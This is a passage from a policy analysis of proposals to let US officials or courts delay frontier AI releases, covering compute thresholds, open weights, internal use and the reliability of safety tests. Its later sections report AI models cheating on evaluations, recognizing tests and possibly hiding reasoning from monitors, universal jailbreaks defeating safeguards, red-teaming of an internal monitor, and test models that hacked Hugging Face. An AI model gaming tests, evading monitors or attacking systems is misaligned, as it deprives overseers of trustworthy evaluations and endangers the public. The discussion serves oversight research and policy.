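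Two parts of Cimino's reply are less convincing. He said the risk threshold came directly from California law. The figures do, but that law, SB 53, uses them to determine what companies must assess and report, and it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, not an imminent one. He also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with a clause barring every other agency from suspending a model.

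Anthropic has given different accounts of how closely the draft bill followed its policy. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that in October the company said the bill "represents the proposals" in its June framework. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. The framework supports Amodei's account better. In it, Anthropic listed court enforcement as one option among several, suggested licensing or rating the evaluators, and opposed preemption unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

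### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Is testing compulsory? | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What they must show | If the tester runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint, June 2026 | Yes | CAISI | Nobody | Not applicable | The developer may release |
| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | Yes | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | One of four violations | Insufficient time is itself a violation |
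| Anthropic draft bill, leaked October 2026 | Yes | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal judge, if Commerce petitions | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release goes ahead unless a judge forbids it |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Yes | Government, licensed private testers, or both | The government, by an administrative process | Unacceptable risk to the public | For Congress to decide |
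| Microsoft proposal, December 2026 | Yes, at the "true frontier" | Government | The government; no agency named | That the model is too dangerous | For Congress to decide |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House bill, July 2026 | The bill relies on incident reports | Not applicable | Secretary of Homeland Security | A trigger such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Not applicable |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, Senate bill, September 2025 | Yes | Department of Energy | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Failure to take part | A cooperating developer may release |

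### Agency order or court order

An agency can act faster than a court. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic took effect the evening it arrived. In the pathogen case under Anthropic's draft, if the evaluator used its full 72 hours, the department would have 18 days to prepare a petition and win a ruling before the launch. Judges can rule within that time, and in an emergency they often rule in a day or two. But a judge who had to settle every technical question without relying on the department would need to hear experts from both sides, and without an order by day 21, the model would launch.

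Cimino compared the draft to the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz uses the same comparison to argue against him. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary must also go to court, but the judge can issue a temporary order, lasting up to five days, before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz argues that officials need at least this power over frontier AI because some of its dangers are irreversible, and that they should halt the model first and argue about it afterwards. He thinks they already did this with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure.

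The Fable case also supports Anthropic's side. If the draft had been law, the department would have had to show a judge an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and it would probably have lost. That would have been right if, as Anthropic's later tests suggest, the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws. But under the same standard, a judge might refuse to block a dangerous model, because a pre-release test rarely shows that an attack is close.

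The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is soon after a test. In an ordinary civil case, the government has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. The FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard may require less. An agency order keeps the model off the market while the developer challenges it, but if the government needs a court order first, the public bears the risk until the court rules.

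Going to court would reduce secrecy. Officials published no test result to justify either hold in 2026, but in court the government would have to state its case in a petition, the developer could answer it, and a judge would normally explain the decision. Some of the evidence would have to stay sealed, since readers could learn from a public filing on the pathogen model what the novice had learned from the model. Courts already handle sealed and classified material, though this slows them down. Congress could also require an agency to give written reasons, as the FRONTIER Act does for final orders.

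A court is a good safeguard against officials who want to punish a company, because they would have to persuade a judge who had no part in the dispute. That matters to Anthropic, which the government had earlier tried to label a supply chain risk. But judges decide only the cases brought to them, so they couldn't correct officials who declined to file a petition against a favored company. Under Anthropic's draft, no other agency could step in either.

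Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by holding all models of equivalent ability to the same standards. Congress would need to word such a rule carefully, because a developer could otherwise defend a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one that officials had not acted against.

The two sides are closer than the October argument suggested. Mowshowitz accepts quick court review after a halt, and Anthropic's framework would allow provisional measures that lapse unless a court upholds them. A law could, for example, let the department halt a release for ten days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. If the department served its order on day 18 in the pathogen case, the launch would slip by a week at most unless the judge agreed the danger was real. Officials could then act in time, and a mistaken or spiteful order would do limited damage. The arrangement would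 still depend on someone in the department being willing to act.

### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027. Stanton reports that a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so his bill should get more attention. He will have to reintroduce it, and Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce theirs.

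The Senate negotiations will also change, because Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, will no longer control the Senate's schedule or the committee's. Their agreement may still be necessary, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The two had been discussing a bipartisan safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the talks stalled in September. The committee had been planning to take up frontier AI legislation within weeks, according to *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

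President Trump could also veto any bill that passes. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation Congress enacted. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful. She thought Republicans who had seen the consequences of inaction might cooperate on safety. The two House bills and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill have bipartisan sponsors, which gives her view some support.

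Compulsory testing has the best chance of passing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all asked for it, and a version without a veto would give the White House the least to object to. A power to halt releases is less likely to become law by mid-2027, the date Microsoft wants. In exchange, Republicans may demand broad preemption of state law, which many Democrats oppose.

Democrats have another reason to hesitate over an agency order, because Trump's appointees would use any new power until January 2029. They include the Commerce Secretary who issued the June order against Anthropic. A short agency halt followed by a judge's decision is therefore a more plausible compromise than an open-ended power for one secretary.

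## Which models and kinds of release would a delay rule cover?

An official or judge can halt a release only if the law covers the model. The FRONTIER Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. Coverage also depends on whether a release includes publishing a model's weights, using a model only in-house, adding a tool to one already on sale, or launching from abroad.

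### Computation, money and ability

Laws usually use training computation to decide which models they cover because a company plans the size of a training run in advance, so it knows whether the law will apply before anyone has tested the model. Under SB 53, a company that has started training counts as a frontier developer if it intends to use enough computation, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

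Outsiders find a model's computation figure harder to check. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the notable models in a database from the research group Epoch AI have no such figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as the technology changes. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so the threshold covers more models over time, including harmless ones. The law firm Orrick warns of this in its guide *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Better training methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

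Revenue and spending thresholds exempt universities and start-ups, but they also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act uses these thresholds only to decide which developers have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model regardless of its developer's revenue or spending.

Measured ability is closest to what legislators worry about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested, and no single measure captures ability well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models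 had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities because of differences in later training.

| Law or proposal | Computation | Money | Measured ability | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | More than 10²⁶ | No test for emergency orders; revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | None | The Under Secretary, upward only |
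| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for heavier duties | None | The legislature, after yearly state recommendations |
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10²⁵ | None | The Commission can designate models of equivalent ability | The Commission |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force; voluntary access) | None | None | Classified test of hacking ability | The NSA director sets the benchmark |
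| Anthropic framework (proposal) | More than 10²⁵ | $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Perhaps later | An agency would review the criteria yearly |

### The 10²⁶ problem

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

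The word "most" leaves some doubt about the strongest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the later stages of training, citing a clarification from Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 could still have used more than that. So it is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would have covered the two models that the Commerce Department held back in June.

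The bill counts the computation used in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. Suppose the pathogen model took 7 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10²⁵ is below the bill's threshold, so the Secretary could not suspend the model, regardless of the test result. If the developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ on an update six months after launch, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the bill would apply, but the public would already have the model.

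Developers often train a large model and then use its answers to train a smaller one. Training the smaller model can take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill doesn't mention the computation used to train the large one. A smaller model below the threshold would therefore be outside the bill unless the Secretary had already suspended the large model.

The clause that makes the bill the only way for the federal government to halt a model applies only to frontier models. Commerce could therefore still try to stop the pathogen model at 9 × 10²⁵ with an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and the bill's deadlines and hearings wouldn't apply.

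The Under Secretary could not fix the gap, because Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives text allows the Under Secretary to "increase" the computation threshold but not lower it. The same section requires a threshold that covers models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do that. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and a new model with that ability would fall outside the bill. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise it.

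California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the bill's definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the state's technology department only recommends changes each year.

There is a reasonable case for letting the threshold move only upward, because this stops an official from extending emergency powers to start-ups and universities without a vote in Congress and gives companies a rule they can plan around. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's thresholds as clear and narrow, though it argues that the definition of a frontier model could be better. A spending test would also protect small developers, without exempting the largest companies' efficient models.

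Anthropic's framework works this way, with a lower threshold of 10²⁵ and tests of revenue and spending. The pathogen model used about nine times that much computation, so the framework would cover it if the developer were large enough. The tenfold difference between the two thresholds amounts to about 19 months of growth in computation, at a rate of 4.3-fold a year. Anthropic also expects that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall further, and suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on ability. Anthropic's threshold fits Kaplan's evidence better than the higher one does, though a regulator will need the power to raise or lower any fixed number.

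### Open-weight models

An order against an open-weight model has to come before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. That last group might include a website that kept distributing the weights in partnership with the developer, but it would not include someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded them.

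Before the release, the Secretary could forbid the developer from publishing the pathogen model's weights but let it run the model on its own servers, where the developer can filter requests and cut off suspicious users.

To delay a release of model weights, the Secretary would first have to know it was coming. Under the bill, publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new transparency report, but the developer may publish the report and the weights on the same day. A waiting period that applied only to weight releases would give officials time to act. Microsoft's exemption would instead exclude open-weight models. A size test would spare smaller developers without excluding open-weight releases, the only kind that no later order can reverse.

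### Models used only inside the company

Delaying a release doesn't prevent harm that begins inside the company. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were still in testing. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

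Companies also have in-house models that are stronger than the ones they sell. In Anthropic's August risk report, an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three more unreleased models, and that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2. If an order covered only release, the company could keep using such a model to build the next one.

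The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers internal use, so the Secretary could forbid a company to use a model for AI research but let its staff continue safety tests. Amodei's November principles would also let the government block internal use. Anthropic's June framework is less clear. It requires risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones customers can use. But the agency could act only on the risk from models "as deployed", which may or may not include deployment inside the company.

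California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would delay some internal uses of a model but not its release. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company could not use a frontier model to automate frontier research for a set period after the model's weights last changed. During that period, it could still sell the model, test it, train it further and use it for safety work. Further training would restart the period, so the company would have to stop training the model before the wait could end.

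Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, support it because they think it could slow AI development as a whole. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses the bill, though he says that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to do so. The bill would do little in the pathogen case, where the danger comes from customers.

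A limit on internal use is hard to enforce because outsiders can't see a violation. The evaluation group METR had unusually high access for its study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could demand the unredacted records, but the public would still have little way to judge whether an order was justified or obeyed.

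### Updates and new tools

A released model can become more dangerous without a new launch. A developer might connect the pathogen model to software that orders laboratory supplies, or let customers fine-tune it. Delaying an update is less disruptive than delaying a launch because customers keep the version they already have. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order that covers only the new tool.

The bill treats a new feature as a substantial modification if it changes the model's use enough to require a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a new transparency report. The Under Secretary would write the detailed criteria.

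The criteria for which updates must wait need care because many updates fix problems. Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier, and a rule that delayed every change would have kept the weaker safeguard in place for longer. Anthropic's framework calls for a new safety document when a model is materially more capable in a risk category than anything the company has deployed, or when the company deploys a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. A law could use the same two conditions to decide which updates must wait, which would let a company install a stricter filter immediately.

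Customers can also add tools themselves. If a customer connected the pathogen model to the ordering software, the developer would owe no new report because it would have changed nothing. The Secretary could still restrict that use, but might not hear about it until something went wrong.

### Foreign models that Americans can download

As written, the FRONTIER Act covers foreign developers. It defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, so a Chinese company that offers one to American users would probably qualify. Enforcing an order would be much harder. A company with no American assets or staff could ignore a fine of $10 million a day, and its executives could avoid prison by staying out of the United States.

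An order might still apply to American businesses that work with the developer, such as a cloud company that sells access to the model under a contract. It would probably not apply to a host that downloaded the weights independently, because that host neither trained the model nor acts with the company that did. Congress could write a separate rule for cloud providers and download sites. That would make the model harder to get, although anyone who already had a copy could keep running it.

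The threshold would also be hard to apply to foreign developers. The Secretary would have to establish that the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a foreign developer would have little reason to disclose the figure. backslashN's post warns more broadly that international agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can build frontier models with less computation, some could work in clusters nobody monitors. An American delay would also leave foreign developers free to continue, which is one of the main arguments against it.

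### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to selected users first and to the public later. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This delays access for most people while letting some of the benefits begin.

A delay works best against cyberattacks. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the companies that maintain the software can use the model to find and repair them before attackers get access. The delay can end when the most important repairs are done. A delay is much less useful for a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Vaccine researchers could use the model in the meantime, but developing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing software, and the model would be about as dangerous to release at the end of the delay as at the beginning.

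The first stage of a staged release usually counts as deployment already, since a bank that uses the model to repair its own systems is a customer, not an evaluator. The federal bill's one allowance lets the developer postpone its public transparency report until the wider launch if the early users are under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary by the time those users get access. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring advance notice of a public launch, but it applies only when a developer chooses to release in stages.

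Someone also has to choose the first users. A developer may favor its biggest customers, and officials may favor companies they like. Early access to a strong model is valuable, so either choice can distort competition and harm security. A statute could reduce this problem by naming categories of eligible users, such as hospitals, utilities and the maintainers of important open-source software, and by setting a date when the restriction ends unless officials renew it.

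Giving more organizations early access is fairer but makes a leak more likely. If each organization had an independent 0.5 percent chance of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 percent with 10 organizations and 39 percent with 100. A cautious developer would therefore choose a few organizations with strong security. Small hospitals and town governments, which are often the least able to defend themselves, would not get the model until the public launch, when attackers would get it too.

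## Are safety tests reliable enough to justify a legal delay?

Safety tests are better at proving a danger than at ruling one out. An attack that repeatedly gets past a model's safeguards shows a fault. A high score on questions about laboratory work is weaker evidence, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions. A test that finds no danger can mislead, since the testers may have run out of time or the model may have behaved well only because it detected the test.

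Nobody can yet measure the true error rate of these tests. That would require running them on a verified list of dangerous models and counting how many they catch. Even if such a list had ten models and a test caught eight, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

### From a score to a judgment of risk

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company gets from a test score to a release decision. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It assumes that the main obstacle for novices is hands-on laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed. OpenAI therefore gives the model four sets of questions about that skill and compares the scores with a benchmark set by experts.

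| Test | Questions | Expert benchmark | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% |

For tacit knowledge, the benchmark is the score of the experts' most common answers. For the other three, it is roughly the score that one expert in five beats. GPT-5.6 passed three of the four benchmarks, so as a precaution OpenAI treated all three models in the family as High. The rating did not delay the launch, but it required OpenAI to add safeguards, which the company then judged had reduced the risk enough.

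A developer fighting a delay order could challenge several of these steps. Expert scores are a convenient benchmark, but nothing suggests that a novice using a model becomes dangerous at the point where the model outscores experts. Only 12 experts set the benchmark for unpublished protocols, so it depends heavily on the best two or three of them. On the 60-question test, the model beat the experts by about two and a half questions. GPT-5.6 also scored lower than the older GPT-5.5 on two of the tests, which OpenAI attributes to noise or to the tests having become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

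The company concedes that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. Such studies measure "uplift", meaning how much more people achieve with a model than without it, and they come closer to measuring real harm than a quiz does. The British institute's work with novices is of this kind. But the method is unsettled. In late November, NIST asked for public comments on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A month earlier, the data company Scale AI had published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks. It was Scale AI's first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI (which NIST's page and some recent press reports call "CAISSI"), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

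Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure the risks from loss of control or self-improving AI, and that the field has not agreed on methods even for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a statute let officials delay a model for "loss of control risk," they would have no agreed test for deciding when to use that power.

Developers sometimes skip part of the process by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic reasoned in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. This is a sensible way to save time, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, so a regulator who accepted the comparison would need to trust the earlier assessment.

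### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A test shows what a model did for one group of testers in the time they had. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, extra training or longer runs might reveal more capability. METR faced this limitation when it tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more effort would have produced higher scores.

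Besides time, cheating by models is a problem for testers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbade. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

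The answer therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

- about 11 hours if each attempt counted as a failure, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- about 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if the attempts counted as successes, which is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but if a law had set a limit of, say, 40 hours, officials could have used the same data to defend either delaying the release or allowing it.

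### Models that recognize a test

Some models reason in writing about how someone will grade or monitor them, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". OpenAI used another model to look for this in GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning and found somewhat more of it than in GPT-5.5, mostly in artificial tests such as impossible coding tasks. The company recommends treating such a test like one whose questions the model saw in training.

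A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects to be graded, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also act carelessly because it thinks the exercise has no real consequences, which can raise a false alarm. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if that reasoning is honest and complete. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 1.3 percent of cases of a given length, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. This is still rare, but OpenAI treats it as an early warning sign that models could learn to hide their reasoning from monitors.

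More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model write the last reply, and found almost no metagaming. When it checked this method against GPT-5.5's real record, the predicted rates of bad answers were typically off by a factor of 1.2. But the errors were larger for rare behavior, and requests for help with dangerous pathogens are extremely rare. The method works best for common, minor harms, which nobody proposes as grounds for delaying a release.

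METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misconduct. If future models showed much less bad behavior, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle the matter, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

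### Safeguards that fail after the test

Government testers have been most successful at breaking safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final version, so when the model went on sale the public had only OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

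The institute had a better chance to test GPT-5.6, because OpenAI gave it the exact wording of its rules and live feedback on what the filters caught, which a real attacker would not have. In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each attack the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

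OpenAI's own search was much larger, using over 700,000 GPU hours. The best attack it found got past every safeguard and completed 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks. After repairs, that figure fell to zero. Both sets of results can be true, because blocking every known attack does not show that no others exist. In June, for example, Amazon's researchers got past the heavily tested safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

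Multiple layers of protection also provide less safety than they seem to. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of the difficult hacking cases in an internal evaluation. If an attack took three steps and the system had that same chance of catching each step independently, only about 0.7 percent of attacks would get through. But a universal jailbreak removes that independence, because a technique that defeats the monitor once will probably defeat it again. OpenAI therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks than about single lapses, and legislatures should do the same.

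A law that allowed a delay for a broken safeguard should also require a retest of the repaired version. Judging by the tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, a retest would take expert testers hours or days, so it would add little to the delay.

### What government testers have found

The public can judge the British institute's work on American models better than CAISI's. The CAISI evaluations listed among NIST's recent announcements cover the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish such evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST. Outsiders learn about CAISI's tests of American models largely from the developers. Anthropic, for example, reported that CAISI viewed the Fable safeguards favorably.

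The published evaluations mostly measure how far Chinese developers have progressed. NIST reports that CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model of its time but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April 2026 CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Transformer noted that DeepSeek itself had put the gap at three to six months. The two may have weighted different skills, and each had an interest in its own answer. Neither estimate measures whether the model is dangerous, so the disagreement reveals little about how CAISI would handle a borderline safety result.

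Government testers can work quickly when the question is narrow. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. CAISI and the British institute jointly tested its hacking ability and published a preliminary assessment on July 23, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Officials had this result four days before the deadline for publishing the weights, the one step nobody could reverse, but it was preliminary and covered only one kind of danger.

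The institute's £80 million in funding allows it to do this kind of work, and private testers have also grown. METR announced in its *Updates* in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Khan thinks a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since it would have only about five frontier laboratories to examine. The government would first need things it lacks, including access to the models, current testing methods and staff who know how to use them. It has classified intelligence about who might misuse a model, but agencies would need clearances and data-sharing arrangements before testers could use it.

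### Evaluators inside the companies

Many of the most important facts about a model are held inside the company that built it, so some evaluators now work there. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can make it remove certain sensitive details.

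METR's November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research was an early test of outside review. It took about eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could say when it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping competitors.

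A company may have a fair commercial reason to redact evidence, but in a dispute over a delay, a judge or hearing officer could not weigh what the company had removed. An official who wanted to rely on embedded evaluators would need the unredacted version, which the FRONTIER Act would guarantee to its licensed assessors.

OpenAI had stronger rights over METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In a later project, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR reported in October that they had found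 several new weaknesses.

Another difficulty is that some companies pay their own evaluators. METR accepts no money for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but it still has a financial incentive to keep it.

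SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them.

METR's published work so far is evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it reviews. In May, METR (2026) criticized the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning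 threshold. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave it access voluntarily and had no obligation to act on its disagreement.

The dispute over Anthropic's August report also shows how much can depend on wording. The company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. If a statute imposed a delay at exactly two, no available measurement could show whether it applied.

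Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk, because thieves can target any evaluator that holds confidential material. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A law that required several outside evaluators to test every frontier model would have to fund their security as well as their expertise.

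### A worked example: 100 releases

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when few models are dangerous. In a hypothetical example, developers plan 100 releases, and five of the models are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, so it flags four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones.

The test flags four of the five dangerous models and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. Four of the 13.5 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag is right about 30 percent of the time. One dangerous model passes, but a clean result still lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent.

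Officials could add a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes errors independently of it. They would then have to choose whether to delay any model that fails either test or only those that fail both.

| Rule | Dangerous models delayed | Safe models delayed | Share of delays that are right | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Delay only if both tests flag the model | 3.2 | about 1 | 77% | 1.8 |
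| Delay if either test flags the model | 4.8 | about 18 | 21% | 0.2 |

Delaying a model only when both tests flag it causes nine out of ten fewer false alarms than relying on one test, but lets almost twice as many dangerous models through. Delaying a model when either test flags it catches nearly every dangerous model but holds up almost a fifth of the safe ones. No rule for combining the two tests minimizes both kinds of error, so the choice depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do and how much harm a wrongful delay would do.

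A second test helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it repeats half of the first test's false alarms and confirms 90 percent of its correct flags, then a model flagged by both tests is correctly flagged only 43 percent of the time. Two quizzes about laboratory protocols would probably share many errors, because both would flag a model that knows a lot of biology but has excellent safeguards. A quiz should share fewer errors with a trial involving real novices or a test that attacks the safeguards.

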